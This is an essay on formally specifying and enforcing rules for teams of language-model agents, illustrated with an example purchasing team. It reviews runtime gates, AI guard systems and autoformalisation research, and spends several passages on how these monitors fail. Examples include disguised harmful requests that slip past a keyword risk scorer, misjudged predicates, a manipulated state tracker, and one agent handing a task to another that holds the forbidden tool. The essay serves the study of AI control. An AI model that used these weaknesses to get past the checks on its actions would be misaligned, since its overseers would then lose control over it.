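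Invariants are one kind of safety property. The newsletter Computer Things lists them beside transition rules, which compare one state with the next, such as "a clock never runs backwards". Other safety properties depend on the whole history, like "no payment before approval". These also become invariants if the state records enough of the past, in this case a list of approvals. Someone governing by invariants can therefore use any safety property by adding the necessary history to the state.

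A system can easily satisfy safety properties by doing nothing. Lamport, in *Session 9 Liveness*, points out that an algorithm trivially prevents two processes from being in a critical section at the same time if no process ever enters it. Similarly, a gate that refuses every purchase never breaks the budget. A company that wants to buy goods as well as stay within budget needs some liveness properties, or at least a measure of how much work gets done.

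Many rules combine safety and liveness. "The company pays each approved invoice exactly once" means that it pays at most once, which is a safety property, and at least once, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

1. Let *P* be the rule and let *S* be the smallest safety property that contains it.
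2. Let *L* contain all runs except those that are in *S* but not in *P*. The runs in both *S* and *L* are then exactly the runs in *P*.
3. Suppose *L* were not a liveness property. Some finite beginning would then have no continuation in *L*, so all its continuations would be in *S* and outside *P*.
4. Removing those continuations from *S* would leave a smaller safety property that still contains *P*, which contradicts the choice of *S*.

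The split is useful because the two parts need different proofs. An inductive invariant proves the safety part. To prove liveness, one usually finds a quantity that cannot fall forever, such as the number of orders ahead in the queue, and shows that it keeps falling until the answer arrives. Liveness is harder to prove for language models because the queue gets shorter only if the reviewing agent eventually answers, whereas the budget proof holds whatever the models do. The liveness proof has to assume that the agent will answer, or the system's designers have to give the reviewing job to ordinary software.

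### What a gate can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it can only observe one run and stop it when the next step would violate the policy. Firewalls and most operating system access controls work this way. A policy must meet three conditions for such a monitor to enforce it. Each run must satisfy or violate the policy by itself, because the monitor has no information about other runs. If a partial run is rejected, every continuation must be rejected too, even one that would have corrected the problem, because the monitor can't take later steps into account. Finally, the monitor must be able to reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Any policy that meets these conditions is a safety property, so such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

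The purchasing gate refuses a request and lets the agent try something different, rather than stopping the agent. Schneider finds that this variant does not let a monitor enforce any more policies. Monitors can still enforce many policies within the limit. Basin (2012) gives the example of access rules that depend on the history of a run, and "no payment before approval" is such a rule. Several monitors running together enforce all their policies at once, so the company can write its budget rule and its approval rule separately.

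Schneider's commercial example shows the limit of what a monitor can enforce. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller may do nothing.

### Deadlines, and gates that can act

Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "Every order eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, but "every order gets an answer within 24 hours" is a safety property, because once 24 hours pass without an answer, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. The version with a deadline is also closer to what a company wants, since an answer after three years would satisfy the version without one.

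The gate can't necessarily enforce a rule just because the rule can be stated formally. Schneider discusses a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. A monitor can't enforce this rule, because time keeps passing even after it stops the program. If the rule counts execution steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting everything before the last permitted step. For the purchasing team, that might mean freezing all four agents just before the thousandth action after an unanswered order, which would satisfy the rule but leave the order unanswered.

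A gate can observe some events but not prevent them, such as the passage of time, a supplier raising its price, or an employee withdrawing money at the bank. A gate can enforce a rule by refusal only if it can always block some action before a violation becomes unavoidable.

Gates that can add their own actions can do more. If no review has arrived when the 24 hours are nearly over, such a gate can answer by refusing the order. Every order then gets an answer even if no language model cooperates, provided the clock is reliable and the gate keeps running. But this answer is only a default, and a gate made of ordinary software could not supply the missing review.

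A gate can also enforce more rules if it can hold an action back and release it later. Suppose the company wants either both a scanner and its software licence or neither, and each needs its own order. Once the first order goes out, the company temporarily has only half the pair. The second order can still complete the pair, so this is not yet a final violation and the rule is not a safety property. A gate that could only refuse actions would have to ban the purchase. A gate that can delay actions holds the first order until the second arrives, then sends both.

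### Secrets and pairs of runs

Suppose supplier Y gives the company a confidential quote of 50,000 dollars, and a buying agent then offers supplier X 48,000. We cannot tell from this run alone whether the agent revealed anything about Y's quote, because it may offer X 48,000 whatever Y charges, or it may always offer 2,000 less than Y. To find out, we need a second run in which Y quotes 45,000 and everything that X can see starts out the same. If the agent now offers 43,000, the two runs together show a leak, although each would be acceptable alone.

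*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gave such requirements a general definition. A system is a set *T* of runs. It satisfies an ordinary property *P* if every run in *T* is also in *P*. A hyperproperty *H* is a set of sets of runs, and the system satisfies it if *T* as a whole is one of those sets. A rule can therefore compare runs with each other. A limit on the mean response time over all runs, one of the paper's examples outside secrecy, is a hyperproperty because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

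The best-known hyperproperty is noninterference. In its original form, it requires that one could delete everything that users with access to secrets do, without changing anything that other users observe. Clarkson and Schneider also state a variant for pairs of runs, called observational determinism:

for all *t*, *t′* in *T*: if *t* and *t′* start out looking the same to the public observer, they look the same to that observer throughout.

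This variant is too strict for agents built on language models, which pick each fragment of text partly at random. Two runs with identical inputs may differ even though nothing has leaked. Clarkson and Schneider describe a weaker form, generalised noninterference, which allows for this variation by requiring, roughly, that everything the observer sees be possible whatever the secret is. But this is arguably too weak. An agent that undercuts Y by exactly 2,000 dollars in 99% of runs, and offers a random amount in the rest, could satisfy it, because every offer remains possible under every quote. A useful rule would have to compare probabilities.

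One can still use invariants to prove observational determinism. Any violation appears in finite parts of two runs, so one can take two copies of the system with different secrets and prove an invariant of the pair. Clarkson and Schneider show that the same method works with *k* copies for any property whose violations can always be shown with *k* partial runs.

Unlike the budget proof, a secrecy proof gains little from making no assumptions about the model, because it must then allow for a model that copies the quote straight into its message to X. A design can pass only if the secret never reaches an agent that can influence what X sees.

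A gate can enforce that kind of design. Schneider gives the example of a two-state monitor that blocks all outgoing messages after a program has read a file. For the purchasing team, the gate would block messages to X from any agent that has opened Y's quote. It would also have to treat anyone who receives a message from such an agent as having read the quote, since otherwise one buyer could pass the number to the other. This rule is a safety property. It is stricter than noninterference, since it also forbids harmless behaviour, such as reading both quotes and then sending X a standard thank-you note. The company would probably let one agent compare the quotes and have a second agent, which sees none of them, write to suppliers.

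Secrecy also has to be checked again when a design becomes code. A proof that code refines a specification, like the one for seL4, carries over every property of single runs, but Clarkson and Schneider show why it may not preserve hyperproperties such as secrecy. For example, a specification might permit a program to output 0, 1 or a secret bit, without fixing which. The possible outputs are then the same whatever the secret is. A program that always outputs the secret bit is a valid refinement, because the specification allows that output, but it reveals the secret.

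### Knowledge and coalitions

Two other families of logic cover rules about what agents know and what they can achieve together. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) groups requirements about knowledge with those about information flow, because neither can be checked by examining executions one at a time.

In epistemic logic, an agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every run that is consistent with what the agent has observed. "Supplier X never knows that Y quoted less than 60,000" therefore means that X's observations are always consistent with some run in which Y quoted 60,000 or more. By the same definition, buyer B in the double purchase didn't know that the money was available, because its observations were also consistent with a run in which buyer A had just paid. A rule that a buyer may pay only if it knows the purchase fits the budget would have ruled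 out the overspend, and a reservation is one way to ensure that the buyer knows this.

"Knows" is a technical term here and doesn't refer to a model's inner life. The logic assumes a perfect reasoner that draws every conclusion its observations support, but a language model may have the right number in its prompt and still get the sum wrong.

Rules about power need another kind of formula. Alternating-time temporal logic, which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced in 1997, can express that a group of agents has a strategy that brings about some result whatever everyone else does. Take the rule "no two agents can together approve their own order". For each pair of agents *a* and *b*, it becomes

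¬⟨⟨*a*, *b*⟩⟩ F *approved*(*a*, *b*)

The double brackets mean "these agents have a strategy to ensure that", F means "eventually", and *approved*(*a*, *b*) is true if an order placed by *a* or *b* has final approval. The ¬ negates the whole formula.

The purchasing team as described breaks this rule. Two of its six pairs of agents consist of a buyer and the only reviewer, so either pair can place an order and approve it. The company could instead require approvals from two agents other than the one that placed the order. Any pair that includes the buyer would then be one approval short.

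This repaired rule is an ordinary safety property, which the gate can enforce if it reliably identifies which agent sent each request. The rule guarantees only that the remaining agents can stop the pair, and they may not do so. A third agent that approves everything leaves the pair unchecked, and an approver built on the same model as the reviewer may well make the same mistakes.

### Eight rules for the purchasing team

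The table applies these distinctions to rules a company might write. "By refusal" means the gate only has to turn requests down.

| Rule | Form | Can the gate enforce it? | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending stays within 100,000 dollars | Safety (an invariant) | Yes, by refusal | Amounts spent and reserved |
| No payment before approval | Safety (depends on history) | Yes, by refusal | A record of approvals for each order |
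| Every order eventually gets an answer | Liveness | Only if it can send a refusal itself | The list of open orders |
| Every order gets an answer within 24 hours | Safety | Only if it can send a refusal itself | Order times and a reliable clock |
| Offers to supplier X do not depend on Y's quote | Hyperproperty | Only through a stricter rule about who may write to X | Who has seen the quote, directly or through others |
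| Reviews take under an hour on average over all runs | Hyperproperty | No, since later reviews can always change the average | Review times from every run |
| No two agents can together approve their own order | Strategic | Through a stricter rule that requires two other approvers | Verified identity of every requester and approver |
| The team buys only what the company needs | None until someone defines "needs" | Only for the chosen definition | Depends on the definition |

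By this count, the gate can enforce two of the eight rules exactly as written just by refusing requests. For most of the others, the company has to either give the gate more powers or adopt a stricter rule that will also block some acceptable actions.

### A first law of robotics, and institutions for software agents

Attempts to give software agents formal rules are much older than language models. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how a planning program could obey something like Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human being. In one of their examples, a software agent has to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files.

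They gave users two kinds of constraint for describing particular harms instead of defining harm itself. Each contains a logical condition, *C*, such as "every file either still exists or has a copy on tape".

- *dont-disturb(C)*: whatever instances of *C* are true when the agent starts must stay true after every action. This takes priority over the user's orders.
- *restore(C)*: whatever instances of *C* are true at the start must be true again at the end, unless the user's goal requires otherwise.

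The first is a safety property. The second allows temporary disruption, so it is closer to liveness. The planner checks each action before adding it to the plan. If deleting a file would break a *dont-disturb* constraint, the planner can add a step that avoids the damage, such as copying the file to tape first, or look for another way to reach the goal. If neither works, it has to refuse the order.

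Both constraints refer to the state at the start, so no set of *dont-disturb* constraints can be contradictory. But if the company is already one dollar over budget when a buyer starts work, "spending is within budget" is false at the start, so *dont-disturb* does not protect against further spending.

Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent has complete and correct information, that its actions have predictable effects, and that nothing else changes the world. The last assumption fails for a team, since two buyers with provably safe plans could still overspend together. Weld and Etzioni subtitled the paper "a call to arms" and offered their scheme as an illustration of the technical problems, not as the right way to build agents.

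Researchers in Barcelona, among them Pablo Noriega and Carles Sierra, developed electronic institutions for systems of many agents from the late 1990s, using a fish auction as the model. An institution consists of scenes, such as registration, bidding and settlement, each with a protocol that fixes what agents in each role may say and when. Other rules determine how agents move between scenes and which obligations they take on, such as the auction winner's obligation to pay.

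Anyone could write an agent for such a market, so the institution made no assumptions about how the agents worked inside. In a later version of the software, every agent had a governor, a program that passed on the agent's messages only if the current scene allowed them. This is essentially how a gate around a language model works. Obligations could also be reworded so that a governor could enforce them. "The winner eventually pays" is a liveness property, but "no winner leaves the market before paying" is a safety property, which a governor can enforce by keeping the exit closed.

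The governors had one advantage over anyone who supervises language models because their agents could communicate only in a fixed formal vocabulary. Software could therefore decide exactly whether a message was a valid bid. Language models' tool calls also use a fixed formal vocabulary, but the free text that agents send each other does not.

### Thirty properties for a host agent

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) attempts to write down a general set of rules for language-model agents. The first of its two models describes a host agent that receives a user's request, splits it into sub-tasks with a language model, passes these to other agents and tools, and combines the results. The second describes the life of one sub-task, from creation through waiting, dispatch and possible retries to completion,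 cancellation or permanent error. The paper proposes 16 properties for the host agent and 14 for the sub-task.

The properties are formulas of temporal logic. A means "in every possible future", E means "in at least one possible future", G means "always" and F means "eventually". Here are two of the host agent's properties, the second in slightly simplified notation.

- AG(*request* → AF *response*): whenever a user makes a request, a response eventually follows.
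- AG(*invoke*(*i*) → for every *p* in *parents*(*i*), *completed*(*p*)): the host starts a sub-task only when all the sub-tasks it depends on are complete.

The first formula is a liveness property, and the second is a safety property, which a gate can enforce. If payment depends on review, the second formula prevents payment before the review is complete. It doesn't prevent payment after a rejected review, unless the designers define a rejected review as incomplete.

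Allegrini and colleagues sort their 30 properties under headings such as completeness and fairness. By Alpern and Schneider's definitions, 15 are liveness properties, 13 are safety properties, and 2 are neither. A gate that only refuses could therefore enforce fewer than half. One of the two that are neither is EF *response*, which requires only that some possible run ends with a reply. This is a hyperproperty, as Clarkson and Schneider explain for a similar formula, because a single run cannot show that no other run ends with a reply. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014) note in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* that standard temporal logics refer to only one path at a time, so many other hyperproperties, including most forms of secrecy, need their extended logics. None of the 30 properties concerns secrecy.

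The translation from English is also wrong in places. Allegrini and colleagues explain EF *response* as "it is always possible to reach" a reply, but the formula requires this only of the starting state. A system that could get permanently stuck after its first step would still satisfy it, as long as some other first step led to a reply. The English sentence corresponds to AG EF *response*. Two of the sub-task properties may also conflict. One requires every sub-task in dispatch to reach the in-progress stage, and another requires a cancelled sub-task to stay cancelled, so no system can satisfy both if a user can cancel during dispatch.

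A model checker would probably find such a conflict within seconds. Allegrini and colleagues don't report running one, and they leave checking real code to future work, so the 30 properties are best read as a draft specification.

The draft also omits a threat that the paper describes. An agent without access to a sensitive tool can hand an innocent-sounding task to another agent that has access. The relevant safety property allows the host to call an agent or tool only if it has passed validation. The second agent may well have passed, and none of the 30 formulas refers to the rights of whoever made the original request. Allegrini and colleagues also assume for their analysis that the validation module works correctly. Its checks include "behavioral assessments" of other agents, so the validation predicate depends on a judgement that has to be made outside the logic.

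## The gap between a rule and the predicate that stands for it

Many governance rules, like the host agent's rule about validated agents, contain a predicate that a person or program has to judge. A proof covers how predicates combine, through words such as "and", "not" and "always", and takes their truth values as given. If software misjudges a predicate, the formula can be true in every reachable state while agents break the rule the company intended.

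### Reading a fact and judging one

"Total spent is at most 100,000 dollars" uses a number that the gate adds up itself. The ledger may disagree with the bank, but nobody has to interpret anything. Now take the rule that the purchasing team must not deceive suppliers. It looks just as formal:

for every message *m*: *sent*(*m*) → not *deceptive*(*m*)

No database holds the value of *deceptive*(*m*), so the designer has to put something computable in its place, such as a classifier *D* that reads the message and answers yes or no. The gate blocks every message for which *D* answers yes, and we can then prove

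for every message *m*: *sent*(*m*) → *D*(*m*) = no

This proof is as valid as the budget proof. The two formulas differ on deceptive messages that *D* passes, and the proof doesn't show how many of those there are. To find out, the company would have to measure *D*'s error rate on examples.

"Harmful" has the same problem, and "authorised in spirit" is worse. Suppose a manager approves chairs for a new office, and a buyer orders eight at 1,500 dollars each. The gate can check that an approval exists, but the record doesn't show whether the manager would have agreed to that price. Reasonable people might disagree about that, so it's hard even to assemble examples for testing a classifier.

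Undefined terms are common in research on agent safety. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety. Of these, 61% had no stated requirements, and another 24% had only goals with an undefined key term, such as "unsafe" or "private". One benchmark of customer records requires the agent to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a sales lead is qualified, but to answer a nearly identical question in another task, so no single definition of "private" fits both.

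Specific written rules are easier for software to enforce. Hong and colleagues judged that ordinary software could enforce 93 of 126 requirements in three benchmarks for specialised agents, one of which used a policy they had generated themselves. Most of the others concerned tone, invented facts, the order of steps in a conversation, or common sense. For example, an airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and something has to judge what counts as asking.

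A designer can often replace a predicate that requires judgment with one that software can check, but the substitute has drawbacks. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A gate can enforce that, but it would also block compensation for a customer who writes "I want my money back". *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) makes a more useful substitution for data leaks. Its monitor blocks any outgoing email that depends on both a sensitive file and an untrusted document, rather than judging whether the email gives away a secret. It traces those dependencies through earlier messages and tool results. People still have to label the sensitive files correctly.

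### A proposal with three invariants

In 2026 an independent researcher submitted a post to LessWrong, a discussion site with a large AI safety readership, proposing to govern AI by three "formal mathematical invariants". Moderators rejected the post, but it is still a useful example because it includes both the proposal's formulas and its failure rate.

One invariant concerns harm. Every action *a* gets a risk score, and

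for every action *a*: *risk*(*a*) > 70 → *authorize*(*a*) = DENY

with no exceptions. In the first version, a program that looks for keywords supplies the score. The author tested it on 200 requests and reports that 12 adversarial requests wrongly passed, a rate of 24%, so there must have been 50 of them. All 12 presented a harmful request in a legitimate-sounding setting. The program scores surface wording and not intent, so it rated them low.

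The invariant held in all 12 cases because it applies only to actions that score above 70. A program that scored every request zero would also satisfy it, but would stop nothing. Overall, the system missed 18% of the requests it should have denied. The other reported figures are consistent with an even split between requests to deny and requests to allow. If the split was even, the system missed 18 requests, presumably including six with no disguise.

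The author plans to replace the keyword program with a language model and hopes to catch more than 95%. That could make the system much safer, but the invariant holds with or without the change. The invariant guarantees that no later step can override a high score, which is worth having but is much less than the author's name for it, "Non-Maleficence", suggests.

Another invariant is supposed to keep the system's simulated emotional state, *e*, from affecting what it authorises. The post writes this as a derivative, ∂(*authorize*)/∂*e* = 0, for every action and every emotional state. A derivative measures how fast one number changes as another changes slightly, but *authorize* returns ALLOW or DENY, so it has no derivative. Coding the decisions as 1 and 0 helps little. Suppose agitation runs from 0 to 1, and the system denies a request whenever agitation is above 0.5. The derivative is then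 zero at every level except 0.5, where it doesn't exist. A test at randomly chosen levels would almost certainly find only zeros, even though agitation determines the decision.

The author probably meant something that needs no calculus:

for all *a*, *e*, *e′*: *authorize*(*a*, *e*) = *authorize*(*a*, *e′*)

This is a noninterference property, and it has to cover the whole path from request to decision. In the post's design, emotional state may inform the system's reasoning, which includes the risk assessment. Emotion could therefore change the risk score, and through it the decision, even if the last function never reads *e*.

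The remaining invariant forbids the governance layer from modifying itself, and the system enforces this with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the fingerprint, so a match is good evidence that the rules haven't changed since somebody recorded it, but not that they were adequate at that time. A hash of the keyword list would have matched throughout the benchmark while the 12 requests went through. When the author installs the new scorer, somebody will have to record a new hash, and the quality of the new rules will depend on how carefully people review them then.

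### QuadSentinel: logic with language models on both sides

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *QUADSENTINEL*, built a far more capable guard for groups of agents, but it also depends on judged predicates. Before deployment, a language model splits a written policy into predicates and rules, which an expert can review. "Do not publish sensitive info" becomes

¬(*sensitive_info* ∧ *publish_content*)

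which means that the two predicates must not both be true. At runtime, the guard intercepts every action and also every message between agents.

1. A state tracker selects the five predicates that seem most relevant, plus any that the rules for the requested tool depend on. A language model sets each of these to true or false, and the others keep their old values.
2. A threat watcher updates a score for how suspicious each agent's behaviour has been.
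3. A policy verifier works out which rules the current truth values violate.
4. A referee, which is another language model, reads the violations and the threat score and decides whether to allow the action. A stronger model reviews its refusals.

Yang and colleagues tested the system on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents with harmless counterparts, using Reddit's user rules as the policy. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, it was 91.5% accurate, blocked 85.2% of harmful tasks and wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless ones. These percentages fit 88 tasks of each kind, with 13 harmful tasks let through and 2 harmless ones blocked. It did better on every reported measure than ShieldAgent, an earlier guard that estimates the probability that an action is safe. The underlying agent contributed to these results, because a refusal by its own model also counted as a block. Newer models would probably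 improve the results.

Without the stronger model's review, the guard blocks every harmful task but also 34.1% of the harmless ones. The policy is the same in both versions, so the balance between missed harms and false alarms depends heavily on the language models' judgments.

Two case studies in the paper show how this happens. In one, a user asks for a summary of information about dark-net markets. The state tracker reacts to the keywords and sets *illegal* to true, which violates the rule against illegal activity. The referee allows the search because the user only wants information. That's sensible, but the system has permitted an action that violates its formal rule, so the rule is not an invariant of the running system.

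In the other case, an agent tries to delete a temporary log file, and the tracker wrongly marks it as critical. The referee again overrides the rule. Afterwards a person changes the predicate from "critical to system operation" to a test of which folder the file is in. Software can evaluate the new version exactly, and this false alarm won't recur. But the test covers only two system folders, so a customer database stored anywhere else no longer counts as critical.

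Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a bad translation of the policy would undermine the guard, and that an attacker might manipulate the state tracker into reporting a false value. They describe the approach as moving towards "machine-checkable guarantees". A machine can check that a violation follows from the truth values, but language models supply those values and make the final decision.

### Translating policy text into logic

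In *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) divide translation into ontology extraction, which means choosing the predicates, and logical translation, which means writing the formula once the predicates are fixed. They argue that studies that mix the two are hard to compare.

Before anyone can formalize the rule "payments to new suppliers need a second approval", someone has to decide what "new" means. A supplier might count as new only if the company has never paid it, or also if its bank details have changed since the last payment, which is a common sign of fraud. The formal rule is then *new*(*s*) → *second_approval*(*p*) for every payment *p* to a supplier *s*.

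The logical part can also be wrong. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists errors such as a missing negation, "some" in place of "all", and a reversed implication. Reversing the supplier rule gives *second_approval*(*p*) → *new*(*s*), which lets a buyer pay a new supplier without a second approval and forbids second approvals for payments to existing suppliers. When a text contains several statements, a model may also invent a rule, leave one out, or contradict itself.

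The error rate has been hard to measure. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) found that two well-known studies put GPT-4's accuracy at about 52% and about 80%, and attributed the difference to flaws in how they tested it. GPT-4 is now old, but scoring is still difficult. A sentence can have several correct translations, as *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning with Formal/Informal Statements* (2025) points out, so a mismatch with one reference answer is not necessarily an error.

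*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) checks translations of rules into logic without using reference answers. A language model translates a rule into logic, the logic back into English, and that English into logic again. A solver, a program that decides questions about formulas, then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. The paper tests this method on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. After attempts at repair, rules that failed the check showed 1.4 to 2.5 times more drift in meaning than rules that passed, as estimated by a separate, smaller model.

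The check is therefore informative, but Amrollahi and colleagues stress that passing it doesn't establish a correct translation, because an early mistake can survive the whole loop. They also gave the models a fixed vocabulary of predicates for each body of law, so the check mostly tests the logical part of the translation. If the vocabulary defines "new supplier" poorly, both formulas will use that definition and the solver will find them equivalent.

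Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, automate the whole translation from instructions to Cedar, a language for access rules. A deterministic critic checks each draft for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect, and a language model checks whether the meaning is right. Hong and colleagues had hand-coded 23 of the 88 rules in a policy for an agent that handles medical records. Mondl and colleagues translated more of the same policy, copied some rules from the earlier project's code, and tested the resulting Cedar policy on recorded runs. It blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which an agent tried to write to a record.

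Those rates include runs on ordinary tasks, and their meaning is unclear. Two of the most active rules require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before each write. The recorded agents may have skipped both steps, but rules that the model had translated too strictly would produce equally high rates. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the policy they enforced, but not how much useful work the agents could still do. They do warn that developers may switch off a gate that interferes too often.

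### What passes a gate with correct logic

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly the errors that remain once the logic is right. It takes three customer-service policies from the benchmark τ²-bench and expresses the parts that tools can enforce as 45 rules in Lean. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them. The paper then proves that the gate's decisions match the formal meaning of the rules.

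Agents built on five fairly small Qwen models executed at least 33 calls that the rules forbid without the gate, and none with it. A language-model judge that read the original English policies reported violations in 9.7% of episodes without the gate. It still reported them in 5.6% of episodes with the gate, or 6.5% when the gate also explained its refusals to the agent.

Sankar and colleagues audited 88 of the episodes that the judge flagged. Some of the reports were mistaken, including those about 18 roaming activations that the gate had allowed because the phone was abroad. Others concerned requirements that nobody had put into Lean. The true violation rate may therefore be lower than the judge's figure, although the judge could also have missed some violations.

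The audit also found false confirmations, which are perhaps the most instructive errors. The gate checks whether "the customer has confirmed this change" by looking up a confirmation record, which applies to one exact action and works once. The proof covers this lookup, but in the experiments a language model produced the record from the conversation, so a judged predicate was stored as if it were a fact that software could simply read. A real confirmation button would largely solve this.

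### Testing the claim that formal rules expose ambiguity

Supporters of formal rules can reply that policies in plain English have the same gaps. Formalising a rule at least forces its author to notice them, and produces something others can audit. QuadSentinel's "critical file" provides some support for this, since a person could see from the log which predicate had failed and fix it in one line.

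Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, points out that one clause of the τ²-bench airline policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, while another lets any customer change cabin. The policy doesn't specify whether a customer may upgrade first and then change the flight. Two reasonable formalisations of the first clause are that the booking must not be in basic economy now, and that it must never have been.

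| What happened before the request to change the flight | "Not now" | "Never" |
|---|---|---|
| Customer booked economy | Allow | Allow |
| Customer booked basic economy | Refuse | Refuse |
| Customer booked basic economy, then upgraded | Allow | Refuse |

Both versions are safety properties that a gate can enforce by refusing requests, so there is no logical reason to prefer one. A solver that compared them would quickly return the last row as a counterexample, and the airline could then decide which version it wants. The defence is right to this extent, but the solver needs both versions. An author who writes "not now" may not think of "never", and then the ambiguity isn't visible in the formula. The round-trip check wouldn't reveal it either, because "not now" translates into a clear English sentence that translates back into the same formula.

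Several independent translators would help if they read the text differently. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 gave inconsistent results on this clause, but on another they mostly agreed with each other and disagreed with the benchmark. That clause mentions compensation "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" a booking. The models consistently treated a change or cancellation as a condition, which the answer key did not, and they succeeded in only 1 of 24 attempts across two tasks. Translators who shared that reading would have agreed on a formula that did not match the answer key.

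People can also find such gaps without formalising the rules. Cao found 17 by asking a few fixed questions about each clause, such as whether it covers edge cases, before looking at any agent's behaviour. Once someone has found a gap, a formal rule helps keep decisions about it consistent. A later version of the benchmark, τ³-bench, permits the upgrade-first route in one task and refuses it in another, and leaves the policy text unchanged. A single formula enforced by a gate would have prevented that inconsistency.

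A formula also records a choice that the English leaves open. Under the retail policy, an agent may modify an order only once, and Cao notes that the policy doesn't specify whether a failed attempt counts. Sankar and colleagues' gate treats a single-use operation as used once it sends the request, so a failed attempt counts. They acknowledge that their modify-once rule is stricter than the written policy. The gate stopped 1,702 calls, 164 of them solely because of this rule and one other strict rule. An auditor who reads Lean could find that choice and object to it.

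Auditors may not notice such things. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) reports that administrators often struggle to tell what a formal access policy permits, whoever wrote it. In its user study, reviewers of policy changes got the hardest part right 39% of the time, and 93% of the time with a tool that computes a readable description of the allowed requests. The tool can do this because the policy is formal, but the reviewers needed the tool to read the policy accurately. Vatsa and colleagues also found that language models explain such policies fluently but not precisely enough to rely on.

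## What can be proved about a neural network

If a gate uses a neural network to classify messages as deceptive or not, a proof about the gate's logic doesn't rule out mistakes by the network. Nothing in principle rules out proving something about the network itself, because a trained network is a fixed formula made of multiplications, additions and a few simple functions, and its owner knows every number in it.

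Network verification means trying to prove that a claim about a network's outputs holds for every input in a given set. The set usually contains infinitely many points, so testing can't cover it.

### A network with two units

Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be any numbers from 0 to 1, and let the network compute

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, returns a positive number unchanged and returns 0 for a negative one. How large can *y* be?

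The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which carries the lowest and highest possible values through each step.

1. Both *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₂ − *x*₁ lie between −1 and 1.
2. After ReLU, each lies between 0 and 1.
3. The sum therefore lies between 0 and 2.

This proves that *y* is at most 2, but the true maximum is 1. Interval arithmetic ignores the connection between the two units, so it allows both to be 1 at once. The first unit reaches 1 only when *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, and the second unit is then 0. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that methods like this can make "stupid mistakes" through overestimation, although they work well in practice.

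We can get the true bound by splitting the problem into two cases that cover every input. If *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, the second unit is 0 and *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1. If *x*₂ is larger, the first unit is 0 and *y* = *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is also at most 1.

A single comparison determined whether each unit's input was positive here because both inputs depend on the same difference. In general, each unit's input may or may not be positive independently of the others, so each unit can double the number of cases, and a network with *n* units can have up to 2ⁿ. Verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

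Modern tools put off splitting by using straight lines. For *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) never exceeds (*z* + 1)/2. Writing *z* for *x*₁ − *x*₂, we get

*y* ≤ (*z* + 1)/2 + (−*z* + 1)/2 = 1

The *z* cancels, so the lines keep the connection that the intervals lost and prove the true bound without a split. In a deep network, the lines usually lose some precision at each unit whose sign is uncertain. A tool then splits one of those units into two cases, computes new lines for each, and repeats until the bound is good enough or time runs out.

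### From aircraft to the 2026 competition

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype replaced a two-gigabyte lookup table with 45 small networks. Each network takes five numbers that describe the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Each network has 300 ReLUs, each of which can be on or off, so there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

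Reluplex avoids most case splits. It lets a ReLU equation be temporarily false while it looks for an input that violates the property, then repairs the equation later. It splits a unit only after repairing its equation several times. Often, only about a tenth of the units needed splitting.

Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead. The proofs took about eight hours in total. Proving another property for 41 networks took more than four days, and the tool timed out on four more. It also found an input on which one network disagreed with the original table. A further property failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable, so the specification was wrong.

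These proofs concern the scores the networks give. Whether an aircraft that follows the advice avoids a collision also depends on how aircraft move, and Katz and colleagues left that question to later work. They also acknowledge that Reluplex rounds numbers as it computes, so its answers are not strictly guaranteed.

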